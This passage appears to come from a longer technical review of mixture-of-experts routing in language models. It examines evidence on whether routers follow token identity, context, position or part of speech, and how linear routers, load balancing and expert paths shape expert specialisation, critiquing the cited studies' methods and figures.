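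OpenMoE was a weak model that scored 26.2% on the MMLU exam, barely better than guessing, and more than half of its early training data was code. Its routing may therefore be a poor guide to better models. However, Xue and colleagues found equally clear token-level routing in DeepSeek-MoE, which has 16 billion parameters, but not in Mixtral. Based on a social media post, they suspect that Mixtral's developers made the experts by copying the feed-forward networks of a trained dense model, which would leave the experts similar to each other.

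Mixtral is a much stronger model, with an MMLU score of 70.6%. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that specialized by topic in its first, middle and last layers. The router distributed tokens from scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers across the experts in very similar proportions. The patterns they did see looked more related to syntax. For instance, the router always sent the indentation in Python code to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers.

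Jiang and colleagues also counted how often two consecutive tokens had the same top-ranked expert, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance. The rate was 14% to 15% in the first layer, 24% to 28% in the middle layer and 20% to 26% in the last. Neighbouring tokens are usually different words, so routing by token alone doesn't obviously explain why the rate nearly doubles by the middle layer. The router must be responding to something that neighbours share. Jiang and colleagues call this "positional locality", but neighbours share a topic and a sentence as well as having similar positions, so the pattern is not evidence that routing depends on position.

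In *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) trained small models with 295 million parameters and four experts per layer. Models whose routers kept their random starting values throughout training reached a perplexity of 22.69 on English web text, compared with 22.63 for models with learned routers. Drawing new random routers at every training step was much worse, at 26.88. The rest of the model can evidently adapt to almost any fixed routing rule, which makes it less surprising that OpenMoE's routing froze early.

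Fan and colleagues also tried choosing experts once per sequence instead of once per token. This produced weak specialization by topic, but perplexity rose to 24.98.

### Separating the token from its context

Xue and colleagues showed only one MoE layer because they saw no significant differences between layers. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) did find differences in a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*. The model has 40 layers and selects eight of 256 experts in each, plus a shared expert that they left out of their analysis.

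Hayashi and colleagues asked the model for a C function that sorts a list of numbers. Whenever its prediction of the next token was uncertain, they followed several of the options, which gave 851 complete programs from the same prompt. They compiled the programs and grouped those that produced identical machine instructions. Programs in one group differed almost only in comments and blank lines, so the researchers could line them up token by token. They compared the experts at matching places with Jaccard similarity, the number of experts the two tokens shared divided by the number used by either.

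If two tokens share $s$ of their eight experts, the similarity is $J = s/(16 - s)$. The table gives $J$, with the approximate number of shared experts in brackets. Two random sets would score 0.016.

| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 (7.2) | 0.709 (6.6) | 0.101 (1.5) |
| 4 | 0.674 (6.4) | 0.513 (5.4) | 0.103 (1.5) |
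| 14 | 0.618 (6.1) | 0.485 (5.2) | 0.223 (2.9) |
| 26 | 0.575 (5.8) | 0.433 (4.8) | 0.188 (2.5) |
| 38 | 0.616 (6.1) | 0.401 (4.6) | 0.118 (1.7) |

In the first layer, the token largely determines which experts are used. By layer 14, occurrences of the same token in two programs share fewer experts than in the first layer, while different tokens share about twice as many. Hayashi and colleagues conclude that routing depends mainly on token identity in the input layers and on context in the middle layers.

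There is good evidence for the first half of that conclusion, that context matters more in the middle layers than in the first. The second half goes too far, because context doesn't outweigh the token even in the middle layers. Occurrences of the same token still share more experts than different tokens do in every layer, including layer 14, where the figures are 5.2 and 2.9.

The design could also have understated the effect of context. Even the "different" programs are sorting functions written for one prompt, so the contexts hardly differ. Hayashi and colleagues got a better indication by comparing 20 pairs of programs step by step after the point where they split. Averaged over all layers, the similarity for matching tokens fell from 0.578 just after the split to 0.294 after 200 steps, or from nearly six shared experts to between three and four. For different tokens it fell from 0.257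 to 0.086. Only 2% of the tokens still matched after 200 steps, so the 0.294 figure is based on few cases.

The overlap between different tokens is harder to interpret because the router selected some experts frequently throughout this task. In layer 14, it selected one expert for 67% of all tokens, so two unrelated tokens would both use that expert about 45% of the time. The random baseline of 0.016 assumes that the router uses all experts equally, which makes the overlap look more remarkable than it is. Comparing these tokens with tokens from unrelated text would show how much of the overlap comes from shared context.

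The depth pattern may not hold for every design. *Self-Routing* (2026) describes a model that takes its routing scores from part of the hidden state, without a separate router. Lists of the 20 tokens that each expert received most often were noisy in the early layers and showed stable groups, such as punctuation, function words and numbers, only from the middle layers on. This looks like the opposite of the Qwen3.5 result, but the lists show whether the tokens in an expert resemble each other, not how consistently a given token goes there. A first layer could send each token to the same expert every time and still mix unrelated tokens in each expert.

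### Predicting experts from a lookup table

If the token mattered most, a table of each token's usual experts would predict routing well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Parallelism*, built such tables to speed up models that run on several processors. They recorded which experts DeepSeek-V2-Lite selected for each token in chatbot conversations, then used each token's six most frequent experts to predict the six the router would select.

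For the median token, the prediction got all six experts right in layers 1, 6 and 11, and five of the six in layers 16, 21 and 26. For a quarter of tokens, it got four or fewer right in those later layers. Rare tokens may inflate these figures, though, because a token that occurs only once always matches its own record.

In a stricter test, Li and colleagues built the table from a quarter of the data and tested it on the rest. The F1 score was 78.8%, which means the table correctly predicted between four and five of the six experts on average. They also report a "precision" of 96.3%, but precision and F1 should be equal when the table predicts as many experts as the router selects. The higher figure is close to the table's accuracy across all 64 experts, which also counts the experts it correctly leaves out. Most of those are easy to get right because 58 of the 64 are idle for each token.

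Tables also worked on a different kind of text. Li and colleagues used them to place tokens on the same processor as their likely experts, and measured how often an expert was on the token's processor. The rate expected by chance was 25%.

| Source of the table | Tested on | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT conversations | ShareGPT conversations | 46.5% | 46.9% |
| ShareGPT conversations | LMSYS conversations | 41.3% | 39.3% |
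| LMSYS conversations | LMSYS conversations | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| ShareGPT conversations | MMLU exam questions | 41.6% | 35.3% |

On the LMSYS conversations, a table from the other collection kept about three-quarters of the improvement over chance in both models. So much of the link between tokens and experts survives a change of context, at least from one set of chatbot conversations to another. The figures measure only indirectly how well the token predicts routing, because they also depend on how evenly the experts can be divided among processors.

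Hayashi and colleagues cite an experiment by Nuriyev and Kulp that recovered 91.2% of a text's tokens from expert selections alone. This doesn't imply that routing depends only on the token, because the selections for a word can change with context and still identify it.

### Parts of speech

Routing could follow grammar instead of single words. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais tested this in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024), using six models and 5,000 English sentences with each word's part of speech labelled. For each part of speech in each layer, they found the $k$ experts that processed the most of its tokens, where $k$ is the number of experts the model activates per token, and calculated the share of those tokens that these experts handled. The specialization score is the average of these shares.

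Raw scores are hard to compare between models because the score under even routing differs from model to model. The table's "share of possible rise" column corrects for this by dividing the rise above even routing by the largest rise possible. The last column shows how accurately a small neural network identified a token's part of speech from its expert path, the sequence of experts the token passed through.

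| Model | Total parameters | Specialization score | Score under even routing | Share of possible rise | Part of speech identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7B | 48.8% | 12.5% | 42% | 75% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3B | 38.9% | 6.7% | 34% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 16.4B | 43.6% | 9.4% | 38% | 80% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 41.9B | 48.5% | 12.5% | 41% | 89% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 46.7B | 50.2% | 25.0% | 34% | 84% |
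| DBRX | 132B | 51.9% | 25.0% | 36% | 86% |

All six models specialise by part of speech to some degree, most of all for punctuation and symbols, but their routers may be responding to individual words rather than to grammar. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, and Antoine and colleagues report that looking up a word's most common one is right 91% of the time, which no prediction from expert paths exceeded. They also split their data by token, so the same word could appear in both the training and the test set, and the network that predicted part of speech could have learned to recognise individual words from their paths.

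Words that can be nouns or verbs, such as "play" and "run", would give a clearer answer. If "play" took one path as a noun and another as a verb, and each path resembled those of other words used the same way, the router would be responding to more than the token.

Antoine and colleagues also removed layers from the paths. In DBRX, DeepSeek-MoE and Phi-3.5-MoE, removing the first layers lowered accuracy more than removing the last ones. This fits the finding that routing depends most on the token in early layers, since the token itself is a good predictor of part of speech.

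### Is position a separate cause?

The main claim for positional routing comes from Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025), in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*. They studied OLMoE and two versions of Switch, an older encoder-decoder model. One version of Switch has eight experts per MoE layer and the other has 16.

In their most precise test, they checked whether information about a token's position was available to the router. They trained a linear classifier to predict each token's position from the hidden states that reach OLMoE's first router, using sequences of 256 tokens. The router is also linear, so in principle it can use anything the classifier can detect.

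| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Even or odd position | 49.9% | 50% |
| Half of the sequence | 91.7% | 50% |
| Quarter of the sequence | 75.9% | 25% |
| Sixteenth of the sequence | 41.8% | 6.3% |
| Exact position | 3.6% | 0.4% |

The hidden state therefore contains a good estimate of a token's rough position but almost no information about its exact position. It remains unclear whether the router uses this estimate. The router's weights could be insensitive to the direction that encodes position, in which case moving a token would change its hidden state but not which experts process it.

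Actual routing in OLMoE suggests that any effect of position is small. Bershatsky and Oseledets plotted how often the router selected certain experts at each of the first 512 positions, and the rates fluctuated around a constant average. If position drove routing, some experts should have been selected more often early in the text and others later. In Switch, some experts did stay unusually active over long stretches, but Bershatsky and Oseledets say this could come from Switch's use of a single expert per token, or even from a software bug. They also ran Switch with an empty encoder input, which is not how the model normally works.

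They also found that OLMoE tends to route several tokens in a row to the same expert, especially in the middle layers. As with Mixtral, this could be because neighbouring tokens share content.

None of these tests isolates position from content, and in these models the two are hard to separate even in principle. OLMoE encodes position with RoPE, which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, not on their absolute positions. Adding 1,000 to every token's position in a passage would leave its hidden states unchanged. The classifier must therefore be detecting how much text comes before a token, which is part of the context. A cleaner experiment would place texts of different lengths but similar content before the same sentence, and check whether the sentence's experts change more than they do when only the wording of the preceding text changes.

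Bershatsky and Oseledets left larger models to future work, and no later study seems to have repeated the test on them. There is almost no evidence for or against the claim that position drives routing in large models.

### Does the balance shift with size?

The results don't show routing becoming more token-based as models get larger. Mixtral is the largest of the three early models, and its routing is the least tied to single tokens. In the part-of-speech study, the corrected specialization score stays between 34% and 42% for models with 7 to 132 billion parameters. The part of speech is easier to identify from routing paths in the larger models, but these models also have more layers (40 in DBRX, compared with 16 in OLMoE), so their paths offer more clues. The lookup tables carried over from one set of conversations to another about equally well in a 16-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter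 one.

These comparisons can't rule out a drift either, because the models differ in design, training data and number of experts as well as in size. Several research groups had the means for a closer comparison but did not make it:

- Zoph and colleagues trained a version of ST-MoE with 269 billion parameters, but traced tokens only through the one with 4.1 billion.
- Xue and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter OpenMoE with the same number of experts per layer as the smaller one. They gave it less than a fifth as much data, spaced its MoE layers differently, and did not compare the routing of the two.
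- Bershatsky and Oseledets used two Switch models that differ mainly in their number of experts, but did not measure whether position mattered more in one than in the other.
- Fan and colleagues varied the number of experts from two to six in otherwise similar models, but measured only how well the models predicted text.

Evidence from the largest models does not resolve this problem. A word-sense test on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, covers only that model. The DeepSeek-V4 models route by token in their first three MoE layers, but both the smaller and the larger version were designed to do so.

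No study has varied model size alone and measured whether routing follows the token, its position or its meaning. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) uses a suitable method. It records routing in 64 attempts at each problem and compares only places where the model produced the same token, so any remaining difference must come from what preceded it. Researchers would need to apply such a test to a series of models that differ only in size, with the same architecture, routing sparsity and training data, and nobody has published such a series yet.

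## Why do unrelated texts reach the same experts?

The router's only input is the hidden state, so a token's identity, context and position can affect routing only through that state. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues use this to explain why experts appear to specialise and why their specialities are so hard to name. They argue that experts divide up the space of hidden states, and that there is no reason for the divisions to match human categories.

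### What a linear router guarantees

Let $P$ be the router's matrix, with one row per expert. Two tokens with hidden states $h_a$ and $h_b$ get the score lists $Ph_a$ and $Ph_b$. Because the router is linear, the difference between the lists depends only on the difference between the hidden states:

$$\lVert Ph_a - Ph_b \rVert = \lVert P(h_a - h_b) \rVert \le \lVert P \rVert\,\lVert h_a - h_b \rVert$$

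Here $\lVert P \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch any vector. The bound means that tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores, but tokens with very different hidden states can also get the same scores.

A router that selects one of two experts per token illustrates why unrelated texts reach the same expert. Its row for expert 1 is (1, 0), and its row for expert 2 is (−1, 0).

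| Token | Hidden state | Distance from A | Score of expert 1 | Score of expert 2 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | – | 2 | −2 | Expert 1 |
| B | (2, 9) | 8 | 2 | −2 | Expert 1 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 1 | Expert 2 |

Any token less than 2 away from A goes to expert 1. B is much further from A than C is, but it also goes to expert 1 because it differs from A only in the second coordinate, which has no weight in this router.

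Wang and colleagues prove a sharper version of the bound. They replace $\lVert P \rVert$ with a measure of how much the router stretches vectors along the directions in which real hidden states vary most, and add a remainder for all other directions. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite the remainder was close to zero, but the new bound was only slightly tighter than the simple one, and actual score differences fell far below both. They also compared pairs of tokens in the middle layers of five models. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores, but so did some pairs with dissimilar hidden states.

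The bound limits scores, but the router selects experts by rank. If the last expert selected and the first one left out have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the hidden state can swap them. Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 directions, out of 2,048, along which hidden states vary most. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked one changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of those experts may only have moved to another rank.

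Tokens A and B show that hidden states don't have to be similar for tokens to use similar experts. When experts' scores are nearly tied, tokens with similar hidden states can also go to different experts. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use in their summary.

### Most of the hidden state has no effect on routing

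Real routers have far more room for cases like A and B than the toy router does. A router with $N$ experts can respond to at most $N$ directions, and hidden states have thousands. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* describes an exact way to split each hidden state into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that doesn't:

$$h = h^{\text{vis}} + h^{\text{blind}}, \qquad P\,h^{\text{blind}} = 0$$

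In gpt-oss-20b, the visible part covers at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions. The proportion doesn't necessarily shrink as models grow. It is about 3% in both OLMoE and GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters.

In all six models tested with this method, information about a token's language, identity and position was mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. This would help explain why unrelated words can share an expert. However, the blind part would probably hold more of almost any kind of information, because it has many more dimensions (at least 1,920 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with at most 128 for the visible part). Some information about a token's identity must also reach the router, because in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B two occurrences of the same token share more experts than two different tokens do, even in the middle layers.

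Wang and colleagues use the same geometry to explain why experts seem to specialise in certain subjects. They compared 100 general web texts with 100 mathematical ones, averaging the hidden states within each text. Texts with similar averages used similar experts, and averages were less similar between the two collections than within each. This plausibly explains why mathematical texts use some experts more than others, but not why those texts have similar hidden states. The bound can't be used to choose between accounts of specialisation, because it would hold equally for a router that sorted tokens by subject and for one that ignored context, as OpenMoE's largely did.

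The router's weights determine which differences between hidden states affect routing, so Wang and colleagues understate the router's role when they conclude that specialisation comes from the hidden states and not from the routing mechanism. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows that training also ties the router to the experts. When a token goes to an expert, the prediction error changes both the expert's input weights and the expert's row in the router along the direction of the token's hidden state. Both therefore build up a record of the tokens the expert has processed.

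Ahrac and colleagues tested whether experts use the direction in their router row. They removed it from the input of OLMoE's selected experts, one layer at a time, without changing which experts were selected or how their outputs were weighted. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the prediction error by 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction taken from the same experts' weights. The information that routes a token to an expert is therefore also important to what the expert computes, which makes it more plausible that one description could cover both.

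### Load balancing and shared directions

Hidden states in a layer often share a large component. Wang and colleagues write each one as $h_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where $\mu$ is the shared part and $\xi_t$ is what distinguishes token $t$. Suppose every token in the toy example had a second coordinate near 10, and expert 1's row were (1, 0.3). This would add about 3 to expert 1's score on every token, so nearly all tokens would go to expert 1, and it would lose only those whose first coordinate was below −1.5.

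Load balancing penalises this. When scores are small, the softmax is approximately linear, and averaging over tokens cancels the $\xi_t$ terms. With $w_e$ as the router row of expert $e$, its average routing weight is

$$\bar{g}_e \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N}\Big(w_e \cdot \mu - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} w_j \cdot \mu\Big)$$

The weights are equal only if $w_e \cdot \mu$ is the same for every expert. The shared part then adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect which experts are selected. In the toy router, both rows would need the same second number, whether 0 or 0.3. Wang and colleagues prove this for a router trained only to balance its load, so they expect a weaker effect in real models, which also learn to predict text.

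Tests for the effect in gpt-oss-20b and Arcee AI's Trinity-Mini gave different results. In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden states of a text's tokens become more alike with depth. After layer 11 the router's outputs don't follow this trend, and its weights respond only weakly to the direction the hidden states share. In Trinity-Mini, hidden states don't become more alike with depth, and the router shows no sign of suppressing a shared direction.

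Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in the routers to load balancing, but the models differ in many other ways:

| | gpt-oss-20b | Trinity-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | extra term in the training loss | adjustable bias for each expert |
| Optimizer (rule for updating weights) | AdamW | Muon |
| Experts per layer | 32, of which 4 active | 128, of which 8 active, plus 1 shared |
| Normalisation | before each sublayer | before and after each sublayer |
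| Version tested | trained further for reasoning | base model |

The first two entries for gpt-oss-20b come from Wang and colleagues because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives neither. For Trinity-Mini, the expert counts come from Arcee AI's model page, *Arcee Trinity Mini*, and the training details come from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026).

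Normalisation could matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues found that hidden states also become more alike with depth in dense models, except in Gemma 3, which normalises before and after each sublayer, as Trinity-Mini does. The same paper provides a better comparison between DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, which share an architecture. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's router responds less to the shared direction than to the next two, but Moonlight's shows no such pattern. The two models still differ in optimiser and balancing method.

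Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters from the same starting weights, changing only the balancing method. One used a balancing loss and the other used adjustable biases. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between two experts' router rows was between 0.57 and 0.63 with the loss, compared with 0.13 to 0.32 with biases. The balancing loss changes every row on every token, so all rows can pick up the same component from the average hidden state. This fits the theory, which requires the shared direction to affect all scores equally but doesn't require that effect to be zero.

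That distinction weakens the evidence from Trinity-Mini, because Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the router responds to the shared direction, not whether the response favours some experts. Biases can also cancel a preference that remains in the router. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, found this in small models trained with Muon. A direction shared by the inputs to the first router made it favour the same experts for every token. The biases took hundreds of steps to offset this, and during that time the busiest expert received four to seven times its fair share of tokens. Subtracting the average input removed the overload and barely changed the prediction error. The router in Trinity-Mini could therefore respond to a shared direction that has little effect on which experts it selects.

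### Why the balancing batch matters

What counts as "shared" depends on the tokens over which training balances the load. If a batch contains only mathematics, $\mu$ includes whatever distinguishes mathematics from other text, and balancing pushes the router to ignore it. Developers train large models on many processors at once, each handling a few sequences, and often balance the load separately on each processor.

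*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared balancing expert use within small batches with balancing it across many processors' sequences together. With small balancing batches, the router used experts at similar rates on code, mathematics and literature, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15. With large batches, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Larger batches also improved the models. For example, increasing the balancing batch from 4 to 512 sequences raised a 3.4-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 41.6% to 43.5%.

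A large batch has more varied text and more tokens than a small one, so Qiu and colleagues separated the effects of variety and size. They balanced the load over as many tokens as a small batch contains, but drew them at random from the full batch. Perplexity was 8.04, the same as with large batches, compared with 8.17 for ordinary small ones. Variety therefore explained the improvement in performance. They did not report whether the random draw also restored specialisation by subject.

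Wang and colleagues suggest that their result on shared directions could explain why unrelated texts reach the same experts. The shared direction changes from one small batch to the next, so the router cannot settle on the differences that matter. They haven't tested this explanation by training models.

If this explanation is right, making a model larger could indirectly make its experts less specialised, because fewer sequences fit on each processor. Qiu and colleagues could fit four sequences on each processor for their smallest model, but only two for a 15-billion-parameter model and one for a 43-billion-parameter model. Developers can avoid the problem with little overhead by pooling the counts across processors. Whether a large model's experts divide the work by subject may therefore depend partly on this engineering choice, which is separate from the number of parameters.

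### Two solutions to one problem

Wang and colleagues next tested whether solutions to the same problem use the same experts. They took 30 problems from the February 2025 round of HMMT, a mathematics competition for school students, with solutions written by 60 language models. They ran the solutions through three MoE models and, for each solution, found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of all selections in a layer. They then compared these sets using Jaccard similarity.

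Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%, roughly as much as solutions to different problems by the same model. Two attempts by the same model at the same problem overlapped much more.

The figure of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the sets. If two random sets each contain a share $q$ of a layer's experts, they have a share $q^2$ in common and cover $2q - q^2$ between them, so their expected similarity is approximately

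$$J = \frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2 - q}$$

| Share of experts in each set | Similarity expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 40% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.43 |
| 75% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.67 |

Wang and colleagues don't report how many experts each set contains. The sets can't hold much more than 80% of the experts, because even if all experts were used equally, 80% of them would account for 80% of selections. But a long solution might well use most of a layer's experts. An overlap of 60% would be no more than chance if the sets held 75% of the experts, but more than twice the chance level if they held 40%.

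Jaccard similarity also makes the overlap look smaller than it is. Two sets of equal size that share three-quarters of their members have a similarity of only 0.6.

The ranking of the three comparisons is more informative than the figure itself, and Wang and colleagues found similar patterns when they changed the 80% threshold. The ranking suggests that a solution's author affects routing about as much as the problem it solves. But the pairs with different problems had the same author, so the texts were related. A baseline in which both the problem and the author differ would show how much each contributes.

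All the solutions are also competition mathematics, so experts for algebra or fractions could be active in all of them. And two models may solve the same problem by different methods. The test is therefore evidence against experts devoted to individual problems, which we wouldn't expect in a layer with a few dozen or a few hundred experts. It provides little evidence about whether experts handle mathematics or particular operations within it.

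### From reading the prompt to writing the answer

A language model processes its prompt before it generates an answer, and the experts it uses can change between the two stages. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, an MoE model, pairs of related requests. In one pair, they asked about different concepts in the same style; in another, for one concept in plain and in mathematical language; and in a third, for solutions to competition problems in different languages. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. During generation, it remained similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others.

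They conclude that expert use on the prompt does not reliably predict expert use on the answer. But the requests within a pair were similar by design, so their prompts may have shared most of their words. Changing a few words in an instruction can change every sentence of the answer while hardly affecting the prompt's average expert use.

Results from a wider range of requests are quite different. In *ELDR*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how often each expert was active on a prompt and on its answer. They used three models and two collections of requests, one covering code, mathematics, medicine and law, and the other covering many languages. Expert activity on a prompt had an average correlation of 0.69 with activity on its own answer, compared with 0.18 for answers to other requests. Choi and colleagues used this link to group requests likely to need the same experts, which cut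 the typical time per generated token by 5% to 15% on average.

Both results can be right. A prompt about law is likely to get an answer about law, and the two use similar experts. But the prompt's routing is much less useful for predicting finer features of the answer, such as its style. Even a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation unexplained. *MELINOE*, a 2026 study on running MoE models with limited memory, states that predicting which experts to load often brings only a marginal benefit because routing is noisy.

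### Late layers of gpt-oss-20b

In the most striking case, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a question from Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard academic questions) and a Wikipedia passage about the history of Wimbledon. The texts have nothing obvious in common, but in the later layers the model used the same set of experts to process both.

To see how general this was, they found the 12 experts that gpt-oss-20b used most on one handwritten paragraph and removed the other 20 from each of the last two layers. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics. It rose substantially when the text also included an answer, whether or not gpt-oss-20b had written that answer. The removed experts therefore mattered more for answers than for prompts. Expert use for the exam question and the Wimbledon passage also began to diverge once the model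 started answering the question.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is how gpt-oss-20b begins its answers. The model has learned a fixed chat format, in which replies start with the same markers and often with similar words, such as "We need to". Late layers prepare the model's output, so if replies always start the same way, the hidden states in those layers may become alike whatever the prompt is about. The bound then requires their scores to be similar too.

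Two other observations support this. The convergence was weaker without the chat format, and no comparable convergence appeared in a version of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Wang and colleagues could induce the convergence in other models by repeating the input up to 12 times, which strengthened the direction shared by the input's hidden states. In separate work on untrained models, *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found that routing collapses when hidden states do. The standing committee of experts found on exam questions may have a related cause, since those questions share much of their structure.

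The late-layer result is therefore more a warning about method than evidence of a general property of MoE models. A researcher who labelled the experts in gpt-oss-20b's last layers using only chat-format prompts would see the same few experts on every topic and might conclude that they have no speciality. Labels for those experts need to be based on generated text as well.

### Why experts may still be describable

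If the router responds only to hidden states, then fully explaining when it selects an expert requires identifying what the hidden states sent to that expert have in common. Researchers can use the router's weights to calculate exactly which region of hidden states goes to an expert, but the weights don't reveal what that region means. Understanding experts therefore still requires interpreting hidden states, which is an unsolved problem in dense models too.

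Wang and colleagues suggest that experts may be even harder to understand because different hidden states can lead to the same expert. That depends on which differences the router ignores. The bound allows routing that makes an expert easier to describe, such as sending it closing brackets whatever the formula is about, and routing that makes it harder to describe, such as sending it text about both bruises and diodes.

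It may still be possible to describe some experts. Labels from Herbst and colleagues predicted some of OLMoE's routing on new sentences. RouterInterp, which describes experts using features of the hidden state, also had partial success, so hidden states can be at least partly described.

The bound also applies only to which experts are selected. An expert processes the whole hidden state, including the part that has no effect on the router, so tokens A and B could go to the same expert and receive very different updates. The three tests in Wang and colleagues' study compare how texts use whole sets of experts, without examining what any one expert does. Even if every expert had a clear function, two solutions could differ in a quarter of their most-used experts because one involves fractions and the other doesn't. To find out whether experts have clear functions, researchers would need to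 label individual experts first and then check whether each is active wherever its label applies in both solutions.

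## How far do routing choices in one layer depend on other layers?

A label for an expert is useful only if the expert does much the same job each time the router selects it. But after the first MoE layer, every expert receives a hidden state that earlier experts have changed and that attention has mixed with information from other tokens. An expert's job could therefore depend on which experts were active in earlier layers.

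The toy layer from the start illustrates this. It turned the hidden state (2, 1) into (3.08, 1.73), and without expert 3's output the result would have been (2, 1.73). Suppose the next layer selects one of two experts, A with router row (1, 0) and B with router row (0, 1.5). Leaving out attention and normalisation:

| State entering the next layer | Score of A | Score of B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
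| (3.08, 1.73), with expert 3 | 3.08 | 2.60 | A |
| (2, 1.73), without expert 3 | 2.00 | 2.60 | B |

If real models often behaved like this, a description of A would need to include the experts that lead to it. Some researchers conclude that labels should apply to the expert path, the sequence of experts that a token passes through.

### Counting the paths

Take a model with 24 MoE layers of 16 experts, and follow only the top-ranked expert in each layer. The number of possible paths is

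$$16^{24} \approx 8 \times 10^{28}$$

Large training runs use about $10^{13}$ tokens, so almost none of these paths could ever occur. The numbers grow much faster than the number of experts:

| Model | Experts | Possible paths of top-ranked experts |
|---|---|---|
| 24 layers of 16 experts | 384 | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| gpt-oss-20b | 768 | 1 × 10³⁶ |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 1 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14,848 | 5 × 10¹³⁹ |

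Counting every selected expert makes the totals larger still, because a single layer of 256 experts has about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible sets of eight. Paths are a practical unit of analysis only if tokens follow a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

### Do tokens keep to a few paths?

Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a model with 0.9 billion parameters, 24 layers and 16 experts per layer in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*. One version had a separate router in each layer, as usual. In the other, called PathMoE, each block of four layers shared one set of router weights. Hidden states change gradually from layer to layer, so a shared router tends to make similar choices throughout its block.

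Experts are numbered arbitrarily, so expert 3 in one layer has no special connection to expert 3 in the next. Gu and colleagues therefore renumbered the experts so that each layer matched the one before as closely as possible. They then recorded the path of each of 7.18 million tokens, meaning its top-ranked expert in every layer, and calculated the entropy $H$ of the paths in bits. $2^H$ is roughly the number of paths in regular use.

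| | Separate routers | Shared routers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the same top expert in consecutive layers | 62% | 85.6% |
| Path entropy | 22.20 bits | 21.14 bits |
| Effective number of paths ($2^H$) | 4.8 million | 2.3 million |
| Different paths observed | 6.26 million | 5.11 million |

The first row shows that routing choices in different layers are strongly connected even with separate routers, since balanced and unrelated choices would match about 6% of the time. This contradicts the paper's theoretical appendix, which assumes that separate routers choose almost independently.

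The entropy figures say much less. A sample of 7.18 million tokens can't contain more than 7.18 million paths, so the measured entropy can't exceed $\log_2(7{,}180{,}000) \approx 22.8$ bits. The figure for separate routers is almost at that ceiling and may mostly reflect the size of the sample. The 62% agreement rate gives a rough upper limit on the true value. If consecutive choices agree with probability $p$, then

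$$H \le \log_2 16 + 23\,\big[h(p) + (1-p)\log_2 15\big]$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. The limit is about 60 bits for separate routers and 31 bits for shared ones. The true difference could therefore be far larger than the one bit that Gu and colleagues report.

The counts also weaken their claim that tokens cluster into a small fraction of paths, because seven million tokens can only ever cover a tiny fraction of 8 × 10²⁸ possible paths. With separate routers, the sample contained 6.26 million different paths, so at least 74% of tokens followed a path that no other token in the sample did. With shared routers, the minimum is 42%.

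Some paths recur and make sense. Gu and colleagues show paths whose most frequent tokens are punctuation marks, people's names, verbs such as "said" and "explained", or expressions of time. They found such paths with both kinds of router, but they show only selected examples and don't report what share of paths is this clear.

In another experiment, they paused PathMoE after 1.25% of its training, identified the most frequent paths, and allowed only those for the rest of training. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 46.2% with 10 paths, 48.2% with 100 and 48.9% with 500, compared with 48.7% without restrictions. So 500 paths are enough for a model of this size to perform normally. But the experts had nearly all of training to adapt to the restriction, and the experiment used shared routers, so an ordinary model may still spread its work over millions of paths.

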